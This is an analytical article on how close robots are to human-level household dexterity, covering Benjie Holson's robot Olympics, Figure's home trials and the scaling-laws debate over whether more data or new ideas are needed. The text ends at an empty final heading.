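In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson filmed himself doing 15 household tasks. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he promised a medal for each task to the first robot maker whose robot could do it. The robot had to be general-purpose and work without a human operator, in an uncut video at normal speed, but it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He thought robots trained on recordings could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, had no sense of touch, and were accurate only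 to between 1 and 3 centimetres, so he chose tasks that seemed to require more.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Push through a self-closing door (unclaimed) | Pull open a self-closing door and go through (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
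| Tools | Clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Unlock a door with a key (Physical Intelligence, in an easier version) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own hand (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

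The names in brackets show who had done each task by January 2026. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, did ten of them. It published its videos on 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after Holson's challenge. Holson had expected companies to need about 15 months longer. The robot also peeled an orange, but with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts the orange, for a total of 11.

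Physical Intelligence started from its vision-language-action model π0.6 and trained it further on recordings of each task, usually less than nine hours per task. For the sock task, Understanding AI reports, people guided the robot through 176 successful examples, which took about eight hours. The trained robot still took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52% and an average progress of 72%, which includes the completed part of failed attempts. If successful attempts count as 100%, the failed ones got about 42% of the way on average.

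The company said this was not a focused research project and that it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate, so 52% is a first result that could probably be improved. But viewers could not tell from the videos alone that the robot failed about half the time. Holson also warned that it might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock.

The unclaimed tasks are limited evidence of what robots cannot do. Perhaps nobody bothered with the push door because it is easier than the pull door. The dress shirt was impossible for Physical Intelligence's robot because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed in April 2026 that its robot had peeled an orange by hand. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence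 Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. Xingdong Era also used only 120 recordings for the sock task. Neither account gives a success rate, so they don't show whether the faster robot is also more reliable.

### The harder list

Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, set 15 harder tasks in January 2026:

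- **Eggs:** catch a thrown egg, fry one and slide it onto a plate, separate a yolk using the shell.
- **Tools:** wipe up spilled ketchup without leaving any, hammer in a nail, throw a yo-yo.
- **Bedroom:** make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, put on a duvet cover.
- **Fingertips:** open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, sort five playing cards in the hand.
- **Whole body:** carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the trash, get into a car and buckle the seat belt.

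A robot can't make several of these tasks easier by working slowly. It can take 46 minutes over a duvet cover, ten times as long as a person, but it has no more time than a person to catch a thrown egg.

In September 2026, more than seven months after Holson published the list, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks. A robot might still be able to do one of them, since companies may prefer to film their own demonstrations. But companies had solved most of the first list in less than half that time.

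Robots from Figure, an American humanoid maker, have come close to making a bed. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids open a door, hang up clothes, put away headphones and spread a comforter together in under two minutes. Holson also requires a bottom sheet, a top sheet and decorative pillows. By September, one Figure robot working alone could arrange pillows and a comforter in bedrooms it had not seen before, but the task still did not include sheets.

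### An outside assessment

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, graded robots on a wider range of work as of February 2026. Rivière and Denain relied on papers, company demonstrations and interviews with roboticists, and did not test robots themselves. They judged the evidence independently, but most of it came from the companies.

| Task | Grade | Best evidence | Still missing |
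|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | In commercial use | Over 99% success, by roboticists' estimates | Use in places not arranged for robots |
| Sorting packages | Validated in the laboratory | 95% accuracy in an uncut hour, at about a quarter of human speed | Other kinds of package |
| Folding simple laundry | Validated in the laboratory | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use with mixed clothing |
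| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Every part of the task, in homes outside the training data | Consistent success at the first try |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Significant limits | 83% success at threading shoelaces | New locks, shoes and other objects |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Loading a dishwasher, wiping counters | One robot that does the whole job |
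| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | Carrying a bag out of a building | Taking the bag out of its bin and closing it |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | A sandwich, an omelette, grilled meat | Pasta, salad and learning new recipes |
| Assembling furniture | Early research | Positioning planks while a person drives the screws | Tools, varied parts and unfamiliar furniture |

Robots do best when the objects are similar and the workplace is stable. Robots from the American company DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check, but a household's laundry is much more varied than a batch of towels.

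Rivière and Denain estimate that typical robots are three to ten times slower than people. They don't consider speed the main bottleneck, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, or while its owner is out. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does nearly seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, but one ten times slower does only two. A household may not mind, while a factory would need four of the slowest robots to replace one worker on an eight-hour shift.

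### New homes and new objects

In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes of medicine off a shelf and drop them into a chute. Each box took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up. Not all robots have this limit, since other warehouse robots already handle thousands of kinds of object. But in a home, training a robot for each new object, such as a toy, would be impractical.

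Home robots have begun to cope with unfamiliar rooms. Physical Intelligence tested its earlier model π0.5 on instructions outside its training data, and the robot followed them 94% of the time. The rate fell to 33% when the company trained the model without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes. Both rates measure how often the robot attempted the right task, which is easier than finishing it.

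The largest recent test is Figure's trial of its Helix 2.5 model, which it published on 17 September 2026. Brett Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
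- To fold towels, it had to bring the four corners of each one together to within an inch, in at most three minutes per towel.
- To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the comforter to the top third of the bed and smooth the fabric, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

An unfinished task earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety. For each task, Figure used the same version of the model in every home. It also checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the recordings for that task.

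Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. For comparison, Figure trained a second model on the same task recordings but without Index, its large collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. That model succeeded in only 8 or 9% of attempts, depending on the account. Nothing else changed and the evaluation was blind, so the videos very probably caused the improvement.

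Although Figure calls the trial "zero-shot", it had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The trial shows that the robot can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar home, but not that it can do an unfamiliar chore. Figure also chose the chores and set out the objects, and the rented houses presumably had no toddlers or dogs in them.

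Figure reported these results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review. Figure did publish about four hours of video, in which the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels (智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026)). The company itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

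Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generalization seems to take about ten times as much data. If the eight hours of sock recordings covered one table and one kind of sock, one step would take 80 hours and two would take 800, or twenty 40-hour weeks. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Helix 2.5 needed only half as much task-specific data as the previous model, so Figure's approach might reduce the amount required.

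### How errors add up

A robot that is fairly good at single steps can still be bad at long tasks. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the robot completes the whole task with probability *pⁿ*. At 52% per task, it would complete three Olympic tasks in a row about 14% of the time (0.52³ ≈ 0.14). At 99% per pick-up, it would complete all fifty pick-ups in the earlier example about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). To complete all fifty 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.8% per pick-up.

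The formula can also give the success rate per toy from the rate per room. If Figure's robot tidied living rooms at its average rate of 56%, and each room had 14 toys, it handled about 96% of the toys successfully. The two rates describe the same performance, though 96% sounds much better. To tidy 99% of rooms, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.93% per toy, so its failure rate per toy would have to fall more than fiftyfold.

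In practice, failures are often not independent. A robot that completed every step in 56% of homes and always got stuck in the rest would also score 56%, and adding more toys wouldn't lower its score. Forecasters who know only the average can't tell this robot from one that occasionally drops a toy in every home, although the two need different fixes.

### Catching mistakes

The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the task. In one of Figure's videos, though, the robot missed the last object on the floor, changed its angle and tried again, 智东西 reports. Let *d* be the probability that a robot notices a failed step and can still undo it. Undoing it returns the robot to the start of that step, so its chance *s* of eventually completing the step satisfies *s = p + (1 − p)ds*, which gives *s = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)*. The table shows the resulting chance of completing fifty steps if the robot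 can retry without limit.

| Success per attempt | Catches no failures | Catches half | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1% | 63% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7% | 58% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% | 99.5% |

A robot that succeeds on 52% of attempts but catches 99% of its failures and retries is slightly more likely to finish a long task than a robot that succeeds on 99% of attempts and never checks. The first robot needs almost two attempts per step, so it takes about twice as long. A forecaster who looks only at success rates for single attempts could be too pessimistic about long tasks.

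Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as breaking an egg yolk. Rivière and Denain consider cooking particularly hard partly because timing makes errors unrecoverable. Retrying also doesn't help when the cause of the failure remains, as it would with a gripper that is too wide for a sleeve.

People can catch the remaining mistakes. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan signals for human help when it can't handle an item. Owners of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, will be able to schedule remote supervision for unfamiliar tasks, Market Business News reports. This help costs money, as it does with driverless taxis.

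### A long shift is not a long task

Robots have already worked for long periods by repeating a short task. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate, and Figure's previous model ran a logistics operation for 200 hours, according to Infobae. A mistake on one napkin does not affect the next. A mechanic rebuilding an engine, however, has to remember which parts are already in, and an early mistake may mean taking the engine apart again.

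Understanding AI reports that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person several minutes at most. Even the two tasks that Holson calls "long horizon", frying an egg and taking out the trash, each took him less than five minutes. Robots take longer to do the same work. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks of more than ten minutes. It compresses what the robot has seen into text and can keep track of up to 15 minutes. That is enough for a robot to remember that it has already washed a pan, but some jobs, such as assembling a set of kitchen cabinets, take hours.

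### Can a general AI model do the planning?

Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that he wasn't worried about long tasks. He thinks robot companies should build up skills that last five to ten minutes, and he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning. This division of labour has already begun. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots keep track of their progress, and that Musk has described xAI's Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus.

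Holson's experience supports Gervet on one point. He told Scientific American that language models could list the steps for making tea two or three years earlier, but that "ordering the steps is the easy part" and picking up and filling the teapot is hard.

General knowledge doesn't seem to be enough for difficult physical tasks. Physical Intelligence took a standard model trained on images and text and trained it further on recordings of the Olympic tasks, but without the broader robot experience in π0.6. The model completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress on average. One model from 2025 can't show what later general models could do, but its failure is a reason not to assume that a model that can describe a task can also carry it out. Figure trained Helix 2.5 on Index from scratch, without starting from a vision-language model, and it still learned its three chores. A general model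 may therefore be unnecessary for short, familiar work.

*Understanding AI* objects to Gervet's plan because people often learn something during a subtask that changes the overall plan. Someone hanging a kitchen cabinet may feel a screw turning loosely in the wall and decide to use a different fixing. If one model controls the robot's arm and reports only "screw inserted" to the model that plans the job, the planner will still hang the cabinet. Giving the planner access to the robot's cameras may not help, because a loose screw can look exactly like a tight one.

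How serious this is depends on how much information the planner needs from the hands. Tidying toys requires little more than which toys are still on the floor. Repairs and cooking require much more detail, so Gervet's division will probably work for some long tasks well before others.

Good planning also can't make up for unreliable movement. A robot that plans fifty steps correctly but succeeds at each only 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts. A general model might contribute more by checking the results. If it checked the scene after every step and caught 90% of failures in time for the robot to undo them and try again, the robot would finish about 58% of the time. Measurements of how often general AI detects a robot's mistakes would therefore help forecasters judge whether it will solve long tasks.

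### Applying the tests

The four tests of an open problem give different results within manipulation, generalization and long tasks, so each area needs more than one verdict.

| Area | Required performance reached once? | Failures understood? | Measurable gains from more effort? | Do teams share a method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: folding towels | Yes, about 99% in commercial use | Well enough to sell the service | Yes | Mostly |
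| Manipulation: Holson's harder list | No announced solution | Partly | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| Generalization: familiar chores in new homes | No, 56% in Figure's trial | Unclear | Yes, from about 9% to 56% | They pretrain on broad data, but of different kinds |
| Generalization: new chores without new recordings | Not at a human level | Poorly | Unclear | No |
| Long tasks: work that takes a person hours | No | In outline: errors add up and memory is short | Some, in memory | No, some add a separate planner |

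Folding towels is an engineering problem with a known solution, and so are other slow, repetitive tasks with similar objects. Holson's harder list probably includes both problems of this kind and problems that are still open. He suspected that turning to page 67 might not be very difficult, but he called the duvet cover the "grand-daddy of challenges", so a forecaster should estimate separately when robots will manage each task.

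Doing familiar chores in new homes would fit degree III or IV on Mankins's scale. Training on more varied data clearly helps, but nobody has shown that it can raise the success rate from 56% to the 99% or so that a household might expect. Doing new chores without new recordings is still an open problem. Rivière and Denain found that, as of February 2026, no robot had learned a new recipe from a handful of demonstrations by building on cooking skills it already had.

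Tasks that take hours are also an open problem, though engineers know part of the solution. They can calculate how much better a robot must become at each step, or at catching its own mistakes, to complete a task with fifty steps. But they don't yet know how to give it the judgment to change its plan when the thirtieth step reveals a problem with the tenth.

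## Does dexterity need more data or a new idea?

Figure's robot became much better at chores in unfamiliar homes after the company trained it on a large collection of human videos. Some roboticists take results like this as a sign that dexterity is now an engineering problem that mainly requires more recordings and larger models. Others think the recordings lack something dexterity depends on and expect robots to stop improving well short of human ability.

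### The case for data

Language models improved for years as developers gave them more text and computing power. Researchers described the trend with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of its training data or the computing power used to train it. If robots follow similar laws, a company can estimate what an improvement will cost before paying for it.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that a robot that can run a household doesn't require "profoundly, deeply different ideas". He thinks researchers roughly know the pieces and have to combine them, though he added that this can be as hard as inventing something new. He is optimistic partly because robots trained on enough variety begin to recombine their skills. One of the company's robots accidentally took two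 T-shirts out of a bin. When the extra shirt got in the way of folding the other, the robot threw it back, which Levine's team hadn't known it would do.

Several teams have measured how robot models improve with scale. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) and *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used more recordings of physical work in pretraining, the broad training that comes before a model learns a particular task. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *Motus2* (2026) increased the amount of video filmed from a person's point of view. *ScaleVLA* (2026) and *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated arm more demonstrations of tasks that require accuracy.

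| Study | What increased | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Recordings, up to 270,000 hours | Power law | Lower prediction error on 16 sets of tasks |
| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | Robot recordings, 3,000 to 20,000 hours | Steady rise without levelling off | Higher success rates |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human video, 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Straight line against the logarithm of hours | Average task completion up from 0.30 to 0.71 |
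| *Motus2* | Stereo human video, 2,000 to 20,000 hours | Straight line against the logarithm of hours | Lower error in predicting human movements |
| *ScaleVLA* | Model size, 2 to 552 billion parameters | Largest gains with few demonstrations | Success up from 39.4% to 77.4% with five demonstrations per task, in simulation |
| *RoboJEPA* | Model size, 22 million to 8 billion parameters | Power law with a changing exponent | Prediction error close to its floor |
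| Xu and colleagues | Simulated demonstrations, mostly 200 to 2,000 | Power law for the failure rate | Slower gains as tolerances tighten |

These results are good evidence that more data helps. The study by Zheng and colleagues is especially useful because they also tested real robots. They pretrained a model on different amounts of video, then gave each version the same teleoperated demonstrations, usually 100 per task. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate a card from a tightly stacked deck, move fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. The completion score gives partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

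Generalist also found that a model has to be large enough to benefit. Its 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving.

### How far can the curves go?

Generalist uses the formula *L(D) = (D_c / D)^α*, where *L* is the prediction error, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If *α* were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving it would take 1,024 times as much data. Even if the formula predicts the error accurately, reaching a lower error can therefore take more data than a developer can afford to collect.

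This formula also assumes that the error can get arbitrarily close to zero. *Mind to Hand* (2025) uses a formula with a floor, *L = E + B / D^β*, where *E* is the error that remains however much data the model gets. The two curves can look very similar until the error approaches the floor. *RoboJEPA* appears to be close to its floor with its current data and training, though better data might lower that floor.

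Zheng and colleagues fitted their squared error, *L*, with *L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D*. *D* is presumably in thousands of hours, so the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000. They say *D* is in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. They sensibly decline to extrapolate. The line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it must flatten before then. If the completion score also continued in a straight line, it would reach 1.0 at roughly 170,000 hours. Generalist already has more hours of recordings than that, though of a different kind, and doesn't claim that its robots can do everything.

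Most of these curves also measure how well a model predicts a person's movements, but customers care whether the robot finishes the job. Zheng and colleagues found that prediction and task success improved together. But Xu and colleagues found that prediction error didn't always track success, so they counted successes instead.

Their results show how many more demonstrations a precise task can require. A simulated arm had to push a peg into a hole. With 10 millimetres of clearance, the failure rate fell in proportion to *N*^(−0.72), where *N* is the number of demonstrations, so cutting failures to a tenth would take about 25 times as many. It would take about 110 times as many at 6 millimetres and about 180,000 times as many at 4 millimetres. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the tests, and each data point came from a single training run, but the exponent clearly moved closer to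 zero as the clearance got tighter.

Xu and colleagues also estimated a limit that the arm couldn't pass with any amount of data. It was 2.35 millimetres for their standard system and 3.85 without the wrist camera. The limit improved to 1.27 millimetres when they replaced cautious demonstrations, full of small corrections, with direct ones. They could predict the data's value only once they had fixed the sensors and the style of demonstration.

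### What GEN-1 adds

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which reached a 99% success rate at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. Its predecessor had averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a model without pretraining had averaged 19%. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. If that run wasn't cherry-picked, it implies a failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Another robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which is weaker evidence of reliability because a robot that fails on 1% of shirts would still have a 42% chance of doing that.

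These results are impressive for simple, repeated tasks, although the company reported them itself. Generalist also changed the training method, let the robots learn from practice and added human guidance, so the results don't isolate the effect of more data. Its dataset had grown only from 270,000 hours to a little over 500,000. Even at the steepest peg-insertion exponent, that much extra data would have cut failures by about a third, but the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. The other changes probably account for much of the improvement. This still fits Levine's view that researchers can achieve dexterity by combining known methods, but it doesn't support a forecast based on hours of data alone.

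### The 100,000-year gap

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but asks when. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that train a large AI model.

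Goldberg doesn't state the number of words, but round figures give a similar answer. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to read them. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which a team had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

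A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. The table shows how the answer changes with the rate of collection and the amount required.

| Rate of collection | To reach 10,000 years of data | To reach 100,000 years | To reach 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
| 10,000 hours a week, Generalist's rate in late 2025 | 170 years | 1,700 years | 17,000 years |
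| 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year | 4.4 years | 44 years | 440 years |
| 10,000 robots that never stop | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 10,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year, with the fleet growing 38% a year | 3 years | 9 years | 16 years |

A fleet of 10,000 robots would therefore take between 10 and 44 years to close Goldberg's gap, or nine years if it grew at the same rate as Falcon 9 launches. If the fleet kept growing, a hundredfold increase in the data required would add only about 13 years.

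Companies could also pay people to collect the data. At $20 an hour, 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion in wages. That is less than 0.1% of a year's US GDP, compared with almost 1% for the Manhattan Project.

The least certain part of the calculation is whether robots need as many hours of experience as a person would need to read the internet. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said robots will probably need much more, because physical work is more complex. Levine told Patel that nobody knows, and that he prefers to compare Physical Intelligence's data with the datasets for models that handle both images and text, which he recalled were between 10 and 100 times larger.

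Children need far less data than robots. An eight-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 35,000 hours of experience, and Generalist has more than fourteen times as many hours of data. Brooks says any eight-year-old can do all 15 tasks in Holson's first Olympics. Children have inherited a brain suited to using hands, and they can feel what they touch and choose what to try next. The comparison suggests that robots need something besides more data, but it doesn't show whether that is a different kind of data or a better way to learn.

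### How robots could collect their own data

Levine thinks forecasters should ask how much data robots need to start useful work. Once they are at work, a deployment loop can begin:

1. A company chooses a narrow task that customers will pay for, such as sorting packages.
2. It trains a robot to do most of the work and has people handle the rest.
3. The robot records its camera images, its movements and the results. When people correct it, the recordings also show what it should have done.
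4. Engineers select useful recordings, train a new version and check that it performs better.
5. The improved robot needs less help, so it costs less to run. The company can sell more of them or attempt a related task, and either brings new data.

People can teach a robot without controlling its arms. Once an earlier Physical Intelligence model was good enough, staff could improve it by standing beside the robot and giving spoken instructions such as "pick up the cup". Ideally, Levine would like robots to learn by reinforcement learning while they do ordinary work, because then nobody would have to guide each movement.

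Goldberg's proposal is mainly about the second step. He wants companies to combine learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering" so that robots become reliable enough to sell before anyone has collected enough data for a fully learned system. For example, a neural network might choose where to grip a package, while conventional software calculates the joint angles and a collision-free path. Engineers can test each part separately and replace it when there is a better one.

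Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, works this way. Over four years its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 robot-years of data, or about 520 packages per machine per hour. Each machine drops a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. If "a few" means three, the machines succeed about 99.4% of the time. The company has since used its data to develop machines that stack packages, so it has completed the loop from deployment to data to new machines at least once. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but working machines are better evidence for it than a plan would be.

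The loop may still be slow to produce a general-purpose robot. Package-sorting robots could work for 100,000 years and record almost nothing about buttoning a shirt. Failures also become rarer as the robots improve. A robot that does 60 tasks an hour for 2,000 hours a year records 1,200 failures at a 99% success rate, but only 120 at 99.9%. Each time the failure rate falls tenfold, a company needs ten times as many robots to collect the same number of failures to learn from.

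Levine, one of the best-informed supporters of the data approach, says a company can teach a robot a hundred tasks instead of ten by collecting more of the same kinds of data. But he doesn't yet know what data would make robots fast, robust and sensible in unusual situations, though he expects to find out soon. He gave this uncertainty as the reason Physical Intelligence wasn't immediately hiring 100 times as many operators.

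### What each kind of data leaves out

| Source | Cost | Volume reported | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: a robot and an hour of wages for each hour of data | About 20,000 hours of robot data in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | Most of what the operator's own hands would feel, and natural speed |
| Video of people | Low for existing video; wages and cameras for new video | More than 20,000 hours with estimated hand movements; about 35,000 years on YouTube, mostly without them | Force, touch and the robot's own body |
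| Wearable devices | Wages and an inexpensive device | More than 500,000 hours at Generalist | The robot's body, and free use of all five fingers if the device is a pincer |
| Simulation | Computing and engineers' time | Practically unlimited | Accurate contact, friction and bending |
| Learned world models | Computing and real recordings for training | Practically unlimited | Whatever their training recordings left out |
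| Robots at work | Customers pay part of it | 22 robot-years at Ambi | Tasks that no robot can do yet |

Several companies are collecting data on a large scale. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in 2025. But hours from different sources aren't interchangeable. The gap Goldberg describes is in video paired with a robot's motion commands, while Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data.

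Generalist has people wear a pair of pincers that records images and small movements as they perform ordinary tasks, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. These people can work faster than teleoperators because they see the object directly and feel some of its resistance through the pincers. A robot with similar grippers can then imitate the movements.

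In 2025 Goldberg considered video unreliable for training because software can't recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. Zheng and colleagues have since shown that inexact movements can be useful. They estimated hand positions with ordinary software, and the robot improved as they added more of this noisy data. But they used head-mounted cameras, which show the hands much better than a typical YouTube video does, and they also added 829 hours of data with accurate tracking.

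In another of their experiments, a little robot data made a large difference. The model first learned from about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, recorded on similar tasks with the same cameras. It then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88% of the time. It failed when the team left out either this matched data or the large video collection. Human video therefore seems to reduce the need for robot data without removing it.

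A simulation of a robot hand has to be extremely accurate. A difference of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass, and a simulator can easily be wrong by that much about how a finger bends or slips. World models don't rely on hand-written physics, but one trained only on video can't directly learn how hard a hand was pressing.

### The case for a missing idea

Brooks argues that supporters of the data approach have misunderstood why learning succeeded elsewhere. Speech recognition systems learn from sound that has already been cut into short frames and separated by frequency, using methods that telephone companies developed to preserve what listeners need. Image recognition succeeded with networks whose structure imitates part of an animal's visual system, and language models begin with text already divided into tokens. In each case, people had long known how to record the signal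 and reproduce it at a distance, but nobody has an equivalent technology for touch.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including tiny vibrations when an object begins to slip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Video of the first attempt would have shown her movements but not the sensations that guided them.

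Brooks also thinks robots may be learning the wrong thing. Most systems learn to map what the robot senses directly to its next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as sliding a match free and then turning it, and use touch to adjust the plan. If he is right, adding touch sensors to present systems would not be enough.

Brooks's history of machine learning only partly supports his argument. Since 2020, researchers have shown that networks without the special visual structure can recognize images just as well if they train on enough of them. These networks still rely on some human design, because they receive pixels arranged as a picture. But data replaced some of the structure Brooks considers essential, and it might do the same for touch.

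The match experiment can also support either side. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips, and a robot that took four times as long as a person would be fairly quick by present standards. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had learned to use matches with normal fingertips, while a robot trained only on images has neither advantage.

Zheng and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their robot learned to separate one card from a deck by rubbing with its fingers, using a model that received images, an instruction and joint positions but no touch signals. It averaged 0.71 across five tasks, which doesn't establish that it mastered the cards. Still, it made measurable progress without touch on tasks where people rely heavily on it.

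Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that the methods that succeeded with language don't suit robots. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 50,000, but there are too many possible next camera images to list. A model that tries to predict every pixel also wastes computation on details such as moving leaves, which are unpredictable and usually irrelevant. LeCun wants models to predict a simplified description of what will happen, so that a robot can compare the likely results of several actions before it moves.

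Levine agrees with part of this criticism. He told Patel that a model could learn endlessly about the clouds in a street scene and never learn about the pedestrians, whereas text already contains what people consider important. But he thinks a robot's task will teach it what to pay attention to. *RoboJEPA* tested LeCun's kind of model, and the model's error approached a floor as its size increased. This suggests that LeCun's idea won't remove the need for better data, though it doesn't refute the idea.

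Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics disagrees that more data is the answer. The history of walking robots partly supports his view, because a larger dataset couldn't have replaced the tougher motors that made reinforcement learning practical. Robot hands may also need better hardware first.

Touch might be another kind of data rather than a new idea. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand records touch as it copies the wearer's finger movements, and the wearer feels some of the resistance at the robot hand's joints. Amazon's *TACTFUL* robot learned to identify objects by touch from a few thousand demonstrations. If companies can collect millions of hours of such data and current models learn from it, both sides will have been partly right.

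### How good are robot hands?

Some reports say the best robot hands already match human dexterity, while others say that none combines human sensitivity, strength and durability. A robot hand can match ours in finger movement and still fall far short in other ways, such as touch. The hand Zheng and colleagues used can move in 22 independent ways, enough to reproduce most human finger positions, and it can hold tongs and push a syringe's plunger. Even the hand in the *TACTFUL* study, which had unusually good sensing, had only 1,062 touch points, about 6% as many as a person's light-pressure receptors.

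Durability is also a problem. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. No robot hand has been shown to match a human hand overall, so the claim that they match is reasonable only for range of movement or particular tasks.

This matters less for tasks that don't require a human-like hand. People wearing Generalist's pincers can do a great variety of everyday work, so a simple gripper is physically capable of it, and the main problem is the robot's control and sensing. For a job that people can't do with pincers, such as sorting playing cards held in one hand, the robot may need a better hand before more training can help.

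### Which results would decide it?

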